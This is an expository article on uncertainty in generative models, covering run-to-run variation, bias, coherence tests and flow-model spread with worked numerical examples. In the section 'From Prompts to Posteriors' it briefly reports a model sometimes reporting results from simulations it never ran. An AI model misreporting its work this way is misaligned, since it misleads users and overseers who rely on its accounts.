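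A model's abilities can also depend on when its training stops. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested when Pythia models learn to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At each of the two largest sizes, the models trained from all ten seeds learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared suddenly, at different points in training for different models, when the relevant attention patterns formed. Copying these patterns into a checkpoint from just before the jump recovered most of the ability. If a developer stops every run at the same step, some models may have an ability that others are about to acquire.

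Larger language models show a similar contrast between loss and abilities. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 between runs. Changing only the initial weights produced nearly as much variation as changing both the initial weights and the data order. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with eight random seeds on models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Perplexity, a measure based on the average loss, was relatively stable, but accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial weights changed.

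Sometimes repeated training runs fall into separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with 0.5 billion weights, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times, and continued training each copy. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data, one group of copies scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, so the average score describes neither group. Copies of a model three times as large all learned the format from the same data mixture.

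Some results are more consistent across training runs than others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a preliminary round of training on artificial data, using three random seeds of a model with 3 billion weights. The effect on each category of practical task had the same sign with all three seeds, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question benchmark. A difference of a few points between two training methods can therefore be due to chance, even on a large test.

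Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) provide the most detailed measurements for image generators in *The FID Lottery*. They trained several hundred flow-matching networks on ImageNet photographs and scored each with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for a closer match. Across 25 training runs of one model, the average score was 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Drawing new images from the same network changed the score by only 0.14. Using more images would reduce this sampling variation but not the variation between training runs.

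Dufour and colleagues then varied one source of chance at a time. Varying only the noise in the training loss reproduced 77% of the full standard deviation, varying only the initial weights 67%, and varying only the data order 51%. If these effects were independent, their combined standard deviation would be 0.50, but the observed one was 0.44, so they overlap. When all the seeds were the same, tiny rounding differences between processors still moved the final weights apart by about 5–6% of their size, but this had almost no effect on FID.

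Longer training improved the FID scores, but the runs still differed. Their standard deviation stayed at roughly 1–2% of the average FID for every model size and training length tested, so the absolute differences shrank as the average improved. Networks with different scores must generate different distributions, but even networks with the same score may do so, because FID is only a summary of the distribution.

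### Why unlimited data may not settle it

If the model can represent p* exactly, the data is unlimited and training finds the lowest possible loss, every seed gives the same predictions wherever there is data. Training variation can persist when any of these conditions fails. Jiménez and colleagues note that it is present even with infinite data, but this can be true only if one of the other two conditions fails.

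A model that is too simple to fit the data may have several equally good solutions. Suppose the data forms three tight, equally common clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the model can generate only two clusters of the same width. Its best option is to put one cluster on a corner and the other about halfway between the remaining two, where there is no data. There are three ways to do this, and by symmetry they all have the same loss. Which pair of corners the model merges depends on the random seed, and more data would not favour any of the three.

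Allowing a third cluster makes the right answer possible, but training can still stall with two clusters on one corner and the third between the other two corners. Large networks can stop short of the best solution in more complicated ways. The random batches and noise, which are new at each step, also keep the weights moving unless the size of each adjustment shrinks towards zero. Dufour and colleagues think this is why longer training did not remove the variation between their image models.

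The remaining case is an input that the data doesn't cover, such as location 1 in Young's example. Two networks could match the true process perfectly at location 0 and give opposite predictions at location 1.

### Separating data variation from training variation

Let m be the average of a model's samples for one input. It depends on the dataset D and on the chance events in training, γ (gamma). Jiménez and colleagues apply the law of total variance to separate the two:

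Var(m) = E_D[Var_γ(m|D)] + Var_D(E_γ[m|D])

The term E_D[Var_γ(m|D)] is the variance between seeds on one dataset, averaged over datasets. The term Var_D(E_γ[m|D]) is the variance between datasets after averaging over seeds. In an invented example, four weather models, trained on two datasets with two seeds each, predict the following average temperatures, in °C, for the same afternoon.

| Invented example | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean over seeds | Variance over seeds |
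|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 18 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Dataset B | 23 | 27 | 25 | 4 |

The average variance over seeds is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The two dataset means, 19 and 25, are each 3 degrees from the overall mean of 22, so the variance between datasets is 9. The total variance is 2.5 + 9 = 11.5, which matches the direct calculation from the four predictions, (16 + 4 + 1 + 25)/4 = 11.5.

A developer who has only dataset A would see a variance of 1 between seeds and miss most of the total variance. To estimate both seed variation and data variation on real data, Jiménez and colleagues divide a dataset into separate parts and train several models on each part, using different random seeds. Each part is smaller than the whole dataset, so this method usually overstates the data variation of a model trained on everything. When the researchers compared ensembles with models retrained on fresh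 data, the ensembles missed the data variation.

Neither term includes bias. If the true average temperature is 24 degrees, the overall mean of 22 is 2 degrees too low. The average squared error of the four predictions is then 2² + 11.5 = 15.5. Averaging over more datasets and seeds would remove the variance of 11.5 but leave the squared bias of 4.

### Bias that every run shares

Much of the estimation bias is deliberate. Developers use regularization, which is a set of methods that keep a model from fitting its data too closely, such as penalizing large weights or stopping training early. Networks trained this way tend to learn smooth functions. This makes the learned model vary less from one training sample to another, but it also biases every run in the same direction.

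The normal distribution shows the trade-off. Suppose the model estimates the mean from 10 draws, with a penalty that has the same effect as adding 10 observations of zero. Its estimate is then half the ordinary average, and the standard error falls from 0.316 to 0.158. If the true mean is 0.2, the average estimate is 0.1 and the expected squared error is 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.035, compared with 0.1 without the penalty. But if the true mean is 1, the average estimate is 0.5 and the expected squared error is 0.275. With 1,000 draws and the same penalty, the average estimate would be 0.99. This training method has no randomness, so every seed gives the same estimate.

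Jiménez and colleagues give an example with a curve that oscillates more than seven times between 0 and 0.4 and then flattens out. The observations in the oscillating part have almost no noise but are relatively sparse. An ensemble of regularized networks with different seeds failed to recover the oscillations. A network of that type could represent the curve, so Jiménez and colleagues attribute the error to estimation bias rather than approximation error.

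In diffusion models, limited data can cause a similar bias without any explicit penalty. Wang and colleagues analyse a linear denoiser, which removes noise from an image by moving it towards the average of the training images. If real images have variance λ along a given direction and the noise has variance σ², the ideal linear denoiser keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the image's distance from the average in that direction. They show that a denoiser trained on finite data behaves, on average, as if the noise variance were larger.

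Suppose the data variance λ in one direction and the noise variance σ² are both 0.01, so the denoiser should keep one half. If the effective noise variance is 0.03, it keeps only a quarter. In a direction with a data variance of 10, the same change lowers the fraction only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Fine detail lies mostly in low-variance directions, so this error affects it most. The neural networks that Wang and colleagues trained showed this effect too. With 3,000 training images, the generated faces had smoother textures and resembled the average face. The shortfall in variance disappeared only at about 30,000 images. Two models with this bias can agree closely even though both have too little spread.

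Approximation error remains even when the estimate is as good as the type of model allows. With unlimited data, a linear denoiser learns only the correct mean and covariance, so a deterministic sampler that uses it turns normally distributed noise into normally distributed output. *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (Morales, Jurie and Fadili, 2025) uses a test dataset with eight clusters around a circle of radius 5. If the clusters are tight, a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance puts 22% of its samples within 2.5 units of the centre, so the approximation error adds variety where there is no data.

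Jiménez and colleagues consider approximation error less important for deep networks, because a large enough network can approximate almost any function. But a particular network has a fixed size. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add long numbers. The one-layer networks never succeeded on numbers longer than the training examples, however wide the layer was. They were perfectly accurate on the lengths they had trained on, so tests at those lengths could not reveal the limitation.

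### When the process in use is different

The addition experiment also involves distribution shift, because the training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. Zhao and colleagues trained models from hundreds of random seeds, and at many model sizes the results split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The rules of addition are the same for any length, but many methods that work up to 35 digits fail at 40, and the training data does not distinguish them from methods that also work at 40.

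The true process can also change after training. A language model trained before an election will still name the previous office-holder afterwards, and models trained from different seeds will probably all make the same mistake. Training on more text from before the election would only make the old name more likely. Distribution shift can cause training runs to disagree widely or to agree confidently on the wrong answer.

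### What reduces each source

The remedies differ, and "better optimization" here means reaching a low training loss more reliably.

| Source | More data of the same kind | Better optimization | Another remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data variation | Shrinks | Does not shrink, and may grow | Stronger regularization |
| Training variation | Often shrinks, but may persist | Often shrinks | Averaging several runs |
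| Estimation bias | Usually shrinks | Shrinks if the cause is stopping too early | Weaker regularization |
| Approximation error | Remains | Remains | A more flexible model |
| Distribution shift | Remains | Remains | Data from the new setting |

Better optimization can increase data variation because a network that fits a small dataset too closely also learns the random peculiarities of that sample. The diffusion models that reproduced their training images are an extreme case, because two such models trained on different images have almost nothing in common. Stopping training earlier would make them more alike but increase estimation bias.

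Experiments by Morales and colleagues give some support for the entry on training variation. The researchers trained 30 diffusion models at each of several dataset sizes and measured precision (roughly, how realistic the samples are) at each level of recall (roughly, how much of the real variety the samples cover). The results varied more between runs on smaller datasets. The runs at each size differed in their initial weights, so this shows that training variation grows as data becomes scarce, although the researchers present it as the effect of limited data on epistemic uncertainty in general.

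A more flexible model can also give less consistent results. In the same study, networks with two or four processing blocks varied less than those with one or eight. Morales and colleagues suggest that the eight-block networks may have overfitted. That was a two-dimensional toy problem, but larger models were not reliably more consistent in Dufour and colleagues' experiments on photographs either. After 2 million training steps, the relative variation in FID was 0.74% for the smallest model and 1.42% for the largest.

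## Why samples from one model cannot reveal its error

Without outside information, users can't judge a generative model's reliability by how much its answers vary, for reasons explained below. Users may try this because most of them have only one trained copy, which they can run as often as they like but can't retrain on another dataset or with another seed.

1. A sample depends only on the model's weights, the input and fresh random numbers.
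2. Given the weights and the input, drawing samples adds no information about the true process p*.
3. The same weights are compatible with different true processes.

Therefore, no statistic calculated from the samples alone can determine the model error, which is the gap between p* and the learned process q.

### The premises

A model's weights stay fixed while the program draws tokens or noise, so a sample depends only on the weights, the input and the random numbers. Repeating a run with the same input and random numbers gives the same output, apart from rounding differences between machines. The entropy of 1,000 answers, the share of answers that agree and a language model's written report of its own confidence all come from this output, so they too depend only on those three things.

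Drawing samples adds no information about p* beyond what the weights contain, because p* plays no part in the drawing. The true process influences the data, the data influence the weights, and the weights influence the samples, so by the data-processing inequality the samples can't contain more information about p* than the weights do. A user can still learn a great deal from them. Someone who has never seen a cat can learn what cats look like from generated pictures, because the model was trained on data from real cats. Today's weather measurements or a newly retrieved document can add information, but it enters through the model's input rather than the random draws.

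Because the data are finite, different true processes could have led to the same weights. Suppose ten draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 have an average of 0.3. The true mean could easily be 0, 0.3 or 0.6. A model that copies the average would generate the same samples in all three cases, but its mean of 0.3 would be 0.3 too high, exactly right or 0.3 too low. For inputs that the data don't cover, such as location 1 in Young's example, even unlimited data from other inputs would leave several true processes possible.

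Suppose a formula could calculate the KL divergence between the true distribution p* and the model's distribution q using only samples from q. Consider two cases in which the model has the same weights. In the first, p* equals q and the divergence is zero, while in the second, p* differs from q and the divergence is positive. The model's samples have the same distribution in both cases, so the formula gives the same range of results and must be wrong in at least one case.

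### What the argument leaves open

Samples can reveal an error to someone who knows something else about the true process. People can recognize a generated hand with six fingers as a mistake because they know how many fingers hands usually have. If a question has exactly one right answer, and 60% of the samples give one answer while 40% give another, then at least 40% of the samples are wrong. That conclusion depends on knowing there is only one right answer, and it gives only an upper limit on accuracy. If all the samples agree, they could all be right or all be wrong.

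Spread can still be correlated with error across inputs. A weather model's samples might vary more on stormy days, when its forecasts might also be less accurate. Some flow models produce more spread when they fit the data poorly. A forecaster who has checked that spread rose with error in past weather can use high spread as a warning. But finding this correlation requires real outcomes, and relying on it assumes that it will hold for new inputs.

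Knowing how the model was trained can also help. For the mean of ten draws, the standard error of 0.316 is a good guide to the likely size of the error. It is calculated from the number of draws and their known variance, and no amount of sampling from the trained model would reveal how many draws there were.

### A model that checks itself

Suppose real outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the model has learned a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The model's central 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 1.98. Only about 47% of real outcomes fall inside this interval, but a developer who checks it against a large set of the model's own samples will find about 95% of them inside, so the model will appear perfectly calibrated.

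The log score gives a similar result. On its own samples, the model's average loss is its own entropy, 0.73 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). On real outcomes, its average loss is 4.23 nats. This is the entropy of the true process plus the KL divergence, the log-score case of a rule that *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives for losses in general:

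4.23 = 1.42 + 2.81

The model's own entropy is not one of these terms. It would equal the expected loss if the learned process were the true one, but that is the assumption the developer wants to check.

The same model would generate the same samples, with an entropy of 0.73 nats, under each true process in this table.

| True mean and standard deviation | Real outcomes inside the model's 95% interval | Average log loss on real outcomes | True entropy | KL divergence |
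|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 95% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 1 and 0.25 | Over 99.9% | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 1 | 67% | 2.23 | 1.42 | 0.81 |
| 0 and 1 | 47% | 4.23 | 1.42 | 2.81 |

If the true standard deviation is 0.25, the model is still wrong, but its average loss is lower on real outcomes than on its own samples. Its spread is too large, so real outcomes fall closer to its mean, on average, than its samples do. A model's entropy can therefore be higher or lower than its average loss on real outcomes.

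A million samples would give the learned mean to within about 0.001, but if the true mean is 0, the model would still be off by 1. Ten real outcomes would be more informative, because on average only about five would fall inside the interval, compared with nine or ten if the model were right.

Alamri and colleagues reach the same conclusion by scoring samples from the model under the true distribution, which reverses the usual roles. The expected loss then splits into a bias, a variance between settings of the weights and an average entropy. For the model in this example, the entropy is 0.73 nats and the variance is zero, because there is only one setting of the weights. Both can be calculated from the model, but calculating the bias, which is 0.82 nats (the KL divergence with p* and q swapped), requires the true distribution.

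### When the omission matters

Leaving out epistemic uncertainty sometimes does little harm. Suppose a power company forecasts electricity demand, which varies between households with a known variance of 1 in suitable units. The company estimates the mean from ten households, and its model generates demand from a normal distribution with the estimated mean and variance 1.

For one new household, the model's standard deviation is 1. The forecast's error also includes the error in the estimated mean, which has variance 1/10, so the total error has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.1), or about 1.05. The model's 95% interval therefore contains the real demand about 94% of the time, a difference few users would notice.

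If the company instead wants the average demand of 100 new households, the random differences between households mostly cancel. The model's standard deviation for the average is 1/√100, or 0.10. But the error in the estimated mean is the same for all 100 households, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The actual standard deviation of the forecast error is √(0.01 + 0.1), or 0.33, so the model's 95% interval contains the real average only about 45% of the time.

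| Households averaged | Standard deviation according to the model | Actual standard deviation of the forecast error | Real averages inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 94% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 15% |

Uncertainty about the mean accounts for 9% of the variance for one household and 91% for the average of 100 households. The model would look almost perfectly calibrated in a test on single households, even though it is badly overconfident about totals and averages. This overconfidence affects any decision that depends on many outcomes with a shared error, such as how much generating capacity to build for a city.

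Drawing more samples from the model doesn't reveal its error, and mistaking them for data can make an estimate look more precise than it is. If an analyst added 990 generated households to the ten real ones, the usual formula would give a standard error of 1/√1,000, or 0.03, instead of 0.32, but the estimated mean would be no closer to the truth.

### Models that can express doubt

The power company's model draws each household independently. The most serious objection to the argument is that a model can do better if it generates a sequence in which each value depends on those before it.

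Suppose the training data consist of flip sequences from many coins. Each coin has its own probability of heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally common. A network learns to predict each flip from the earlier flips of the same coin. Because the log score is a proper scoring rule, the network minimizes its average loss by matching the probabilities of an ideal Bayesian predictor. After n flips with h heads, the ideal probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). This is 1/2 before any flips, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two heads.

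Sequences from this network differ from sequences of fair flips. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, compared with 1/4 for a fair coin. An early run of heads makes later heads more likely, so some sequences end up with mostly heads and others with mostly tails. In a sequence of 1,000 flips, the share of heads is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while for a fair coin it would nearly always be between 0.45 and 0.55.

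Now suppose the network is first given ten real flips with five heads. Its probability of heads on the next flip is one half, but the share of heads in very long continuations varies with a standard deviation of 0.139. The corresponding variance, 0.019, is the epistemic part calculated earlier for the same result. The spread of samples from a single network with fixed weights thus reflects the right amount of uncertainty about the coin.

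Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe this kind of training in general terms in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. The training program draws a task, has the network predict a sequence from it, then clears the network's memory and draws another task. The network learns to keep a running summary of the evidence, such as the number of heads and tails, and to turn it into a prediction. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), the network must be able to represent the ideal predictor and training must fully converge for the result to be nearly indistinguishable from Bayesian prediction. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained on prediction and gambling tasks behaved like ideal Bayesian agents and performed similar internal computations.

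### Uncertainty as missing data

In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) offer a theory of why long generated sequences can represent uncertainty about a hidden quantity. They argue that this uncertainty comes from observations that nobody has made yet. If we could observe the whole population, for example, we would know its mean exactly. They therefore propose generating the missing observations one at a time, updating the predictions after each one, and calculating the quantity from the completed dataset. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of values, which they call a martingale posterior.

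Their first example resembles the power company's problem. They draw ten values from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and start from a prior belief that the mean is near 0. The Bayesian estimate of the mean is 1.84, with a standard deviation of 0.30. They then generate 1,000 more values, updating the prediction after each one. In each run, the estimate moves around at first and then settles, but different runs settle on different values. The distribution of these final estimates closely matches the ordinary Bayesian posterior. If they had kept the predicted distribution fixed and drawn from it independently, every run would have settled near 1.84.

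The method requires that generated data don't systematically push the predictions in one direction. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities that the model would give after the next observation. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The ideal coin predictor has it. After one head, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the next flip is heads, this rises to 3/4, and if it is tails, it falls to 1/2. The average is

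2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out that epistemic uncertainty can be identified from whole sequences but not from single-step predictions, as with the fair coin and the two-faced coin. Asking a chatbot the same question in 100 separate conversations removes the dependence between successive outcomes, because no conversation contains the answers from the others.

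*TabMGP* (2025) applies the theory using TabPFN, a network trained on artificial datasets with many different hidden rules to predict missing entries in tables. TabPFN generates further rows of a dataset, and the method builds a martingale posterior from the results. The paper considers general language models less suitable, partly because they are trained to predict text rather than to make calibrated predictions for tables.

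### Tests on language models

A language model's training data also contain many tasks with hidden variables. A document might begin with a student's first few exam results or a chess player's first few moves, and predicting the rest requires estimating that person's ability. Language models could therefore have learned to represent uncertainty in the same way as the coin network.

Falck and colleagues use the example of a clinical trial to show what could go wrong. A drug company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate results for the other 50. Suppose the model's average prediction for patient 51 changes if it generates the later patients' results first. The model's own output has then shifted its forecast without any new evidence.

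To test for this, Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 random zeros and ones and had them generate continuations. In continuations of 25 values, most of the models behaved roughly like a Bayesian predictor, although GPT-4 often didn't. Deviations were more common in continuations of 100 values. In a test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. They also measured how quickly the variation between continuations fell as they supplied more real data. It fell too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5's continuations varied too little when there were few observations.

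Other experiments suggest that the models' starting assumptions are part of the problem. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that every language model tested favoured heads before the prompt included any flips. Models without instruction tuning generally gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Once the prompt included flips, the models' predictions moved in broadly the right way, so the researchers attribute most of the error to the starting assumptions rather than the updating. When a coin switched from 75% to 25% heads halfway through, the models behaved as if they gave older flips less weight.

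Models can also update by the wrong amount. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) showed seven open models up to 100 coin flips, one at a time, and compared their predictions with the formula (h + 1)/(n + 2). The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones separated the coins more clearly but often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

Results are somewhat better on ordinary questions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers kept in the context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Stable averages are necessary for a martingale but don't prove that the probabilities form one.

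When a language model reasons in writing before it answers, the change in its belief should not be predictable from where it started. If forecasts that start at 70% usually end at 80%, the model should have started at 80%. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to rate beliefs at the beginning and end of the reasoning. Across forecasting, moral and political debates, and reviews of research papers, the models tended to move further in the direction they already favoured. On questions with known outcomes, a stronger tendency to do this was associated with lower accuracy, so predictable shifts in belief can be a useful sign of error.

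Reasoning can also help a lot when the prompt fully describes the problem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight types of protein and six possible experiments, and supplied all the relevant probabilities. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal agent's. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact Bayesian answer in the simpler worlds. In the harder worlds, which had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal agent once it could run code. Without code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run.

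Given these results, stronger models will probably update well on clearly stated problems. But Filbry and colleagues gave the models the correct probabilities, so they tested how well the models draw conclusions from a description of the world without testing whether the models' own description is correct.

### Why learned doubt can still be wrong

The coin network satisfies the argument's premises, since its samples still depend only on its weights, the input and random numbers. The samples reflect uncertainty about the coin's bias because the bias varied from one training sequence to the next. The network trained on many sequences with five heads in the first ten flips, and it learned how much their later results differed.

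In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied language models that recommend flights to users with unknown preferences. A model fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model fine-tuned on the users' actual choices. They could also recover estimates of a user's preferences from the fine-tuned model's internal activations. But users differed only in how much they cared about departure time, duration, stops and price. Nothing in the training could teach the model that other features might matter, so it would have no basis for inferring that a new user cared mostly about legroom.

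An error that affects all the training data is even harder to detect from the spread of a model's samples. Suppose a weather model learns from thermometers that all read 2°C too high. The weather varies across training examples, so the model can learn to produce a range of temperatures for tomorrow. But the thermometers' error is the same in every example, so it makes the samples about 2°C too warm without widening their spread.

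The training data can also cover the wrong range for the case at hand. Suppose the coin network was trained on coins whose probabilities of heads were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and is then given flips of a coin with two heads. After 20 heads in a row, an ideal predictor for the training coins would give heads a probability of only 0.573. The share of heads would vary across long continuations with a standard deviation of about 0.026, which suggests little remaining doubt. Further flips would bring the probability closer to 0.6 but never above it. This predictor is perfectly Bayesian and passes every martingale test.

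Coherence tests can't detect such an error because they compare a model's predictions only with each other. Kim and colleagues trained their language model to make its early predictions match its later ones, which greatly reduced the drift but had a mixed effect on calibration. On one set of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.125 for the original model when asked directly. For the retrained model, it was 0.194 with one earlier answer in the prompt and 0.085 with five.

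*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) provides a general measure of how far a model's current predictions depart from the average of its expected later ones, and calculates what this inconsistency could cost someone who bets according to the model. If the probability of an event is 50% now but the model's own expected probability after an update is 60%, an opponent who knows only the model's predictions can arrange bets that guarantee a profit of up to about 9% of the bettor's initial wealth. No opponent could do this to the predictor whose prior is that every coin is nearly fair, but anyone who knew that the coin had two heads could win money from it on every flip.

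## When ignorance appears as extra spread

Samples from one model can't determine its error, but some errors make the samples vary more. For example, a model that can't distinguish two inputs may generate the outcomes of both for each one. Its samples for each input then vary more than the true outcomes do, and the extra variation comes from what the model has failed to learn.

### Error recorded as noise

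The simplest case is a network that predicts a normal distribution for each input x, with mean f̂(x) and variance s(x). Suppose the real outcomes y have mean f(x) and variance σ²(x). Maximum likelihood training minimizes the average of this loss (leaving out a constant):

½[log s(x) + (y − f̂(x))²/s(x)]

The first term penalizes a large variance, and the second penalizes errors that are large for the stated variance. To find the best compromise at x, hold the mean fixed and average over the real outcomes. The difference between y and f̂ consists of random noise, y − f, plus the network's error, f − f̂. The noise averages to zero, so the average squared difference is m = σ² + (f − f̂)². The average loss is then ½(log s + m/s). Its derivative with respect to s, ½(1/s − m/s²), is zero when s = m. The best-fitting variance is therefore

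s(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

Suppose afternoon temperatures have a standard deviation of 1°C and the network's mean is 2°C too low. The network learns a variance of 1 + 2² = 5, or a standard deviation of 2.24°C, and its 95% interval contains about 99% of actual temperatures. With the correct variance of 1, an interval around the same wrong mean would contain only 48%. The network overstates the noise, but this makes its forecast safer. It would learn the same variance if its mean were correct and temperatures actually had a variance of 5.

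Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derived this result for a network with a single variance for all inputs, and concluded that the popular method greatly overestimates aleatoric uncertainty. Their correction removes only error that is the same everywhere. It would fix a network that is 2°C too low every day, but not one that is 2°C too high on half the days and 2°C too low on the rest. Jiménez and colleagues found the same inflation in their ensemble, which estimated substantial noise where it had missed the oscillations.

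A high predicted variance can also stop the network from correcting its mean. The loss divides each squared error by the variance, so errors in a region with high predicted variance have less influence on the mean. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a sine wave of height 0.4 with a noise standard deviation of only 0.01. After 10 million updates, the predicted mean still missed part of the wave, and the predicted variance had grown to cover the misfit. A network trained on squared error alone found the best fit in 100,000 updates. In a dataset for predicting how objects move, the points that received little weight in this way were the most important ones, because they recorded physical interactions.

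However, the predicted variance can absorb only errors that remain on the training data. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that a large network can fit every training point exactly, including the noise. The training errors then shrink to zero, so the loss pushes the predicted variance towards zero too, even if the network makes large errors on new inputs. Jordahn and colleagues avoid this by fitting the variance afterwards, on held-out data that was not used to fit the mean.

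### Flow models that miss detail

Flow-matching models have no separate output for the variance, but they can also turn error into spread. Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance*, studied flow models that generate an outcome for a given input, called the condition. In their main synthetic task, the condition c is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is normally distributed around

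sin(10c) + sin(75c)

The first wave is slow and the second is fast. Neural networks usually learn broad trends before fine detail, so a partly trained network captures the slow wave and misses much of the fast one. At this stage, an ordinary regression network predicts a curve that is too smooth. The flow model's mean is also too smooth, but its samples spread out much more than the real outcomes do.

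Sharma and colleagues smoothed the learned velocity in three ways:

- They stopped the training of a neural network early.
- They penalized a network whose velocity changed quickly with the condition.
- They replaced the network with kernel ridge regression, a classical method with an adjustable smoothness penalty.

The average variance of the samples fell steadily as the smoothing became weaker in all three cases, and also for a step, a single peak and a wave whose frequency changes with c. Across all these functions, methods and levels of smoothing, the excess variance rose with the squared bias of the mean (the Pearson correlation was 0.85, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only ranks, was 0.82). The excess variance was usually about equal to the squared bias or larger.

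Each point in that comparison is an average over all conditions for one model. The correlations therefore show that models with more bias have more excess spread. They don't show that a single model's spread can be used to identify its worst predictions. The neural networks received fresh data at every update, so a shortage of data can't explain their excess spread. It came from bias due to unfinished training or the smoothness penalty.

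### How other methods compare

Sharma and colleagues then compared the flow model with four other methods: a network that predicts a mean and variance, a network that randomly switches off units during prediction, an ensemble of five networks, and a network with a probability distribution over its weights. They reduced the noise to a standard deviation of 0.1 and stopped training each one when its average squared bias was between 0.45 and 0.50. A model that learned the slow wave perfectly and missed the fast one would have a squared bias of 0.50, so all five had missed most of the detail.

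The other methods can also record this error as extra spread, but they distributed that spread differently. They concentrated their predictions around the smoothed curve, where real outcomes are relatively rare because the fast wave passes through its midpoint quickly. The flow model put much of its probability near the top and bottom of the wave, where real outcomes are more common.

A model can match the mean and variance of the outcomes and still be miscalibrated. Suppose the data contain only the fast wave, without noise, and a model can't determine where the wave is in its cycle. The outcomes have a variance of 0.5. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a central 75% interval of about ±0.81, but the wave is inside this range only 60% of the time. The normal distribution's 90% interval contains the whole wave. A model that reproduces the wave's actual distribution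 has the right coverage at both levels.

Sharma and colleagues knew the true distribution in the experiment, so they could calculate coverage exactly. The flow model's coverage stayed close to the stated levels of 75%, 90% and 95% throughout training, while the other methods' coverage deviated significantly. This result is stronger than the correlation with bias, because a model can have the right amount of variance and still give badly calibrated intervals.

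### How smoothing mixes outcomes

Suppose two neighbouring inputs, A and B, are equally common. A always gives +1 and B always gives −1, so the input fully determines the output. A flow model that can't distinguish A from B learns one distribution for both and outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. At A, the true mean is 1, so the squared bias is (0 − 1)² = 1, the same as the variance. A network trained on squared error would instead predict 0 every time, with the same bias and no spread.

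The flow model's samples end at +1 or −1 because training averages the velocities of the paths through each point, weighted by how often each path occurs. Suppose a sample is at 0.5 halfway through its path, at t = 0.5. It needs a velocity of 1 to reach +1 in the remaining time, or −3 to reach −1. If the starting noise has a standard normal distribution, about 88% of the training paths that pass through 0.5 at that time lead to +1. The weighted average is therefore 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−3) = 0.52, which moves the sample towards +1. A sample at −0.5 moves towards −1 in the same way. If the two velocities were weighted equally, the average at 0.5 would be −1, and every sample would end at 0.

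A model that can partly tell the inputs apart gives the right outcome more often. The following table shows the results at A for different probabilities of producing B's outcome. The results at B are the same, but with the sign of the mean reversed.

| Probability of the neighbour's outcome | Mean at A | Variance | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
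| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

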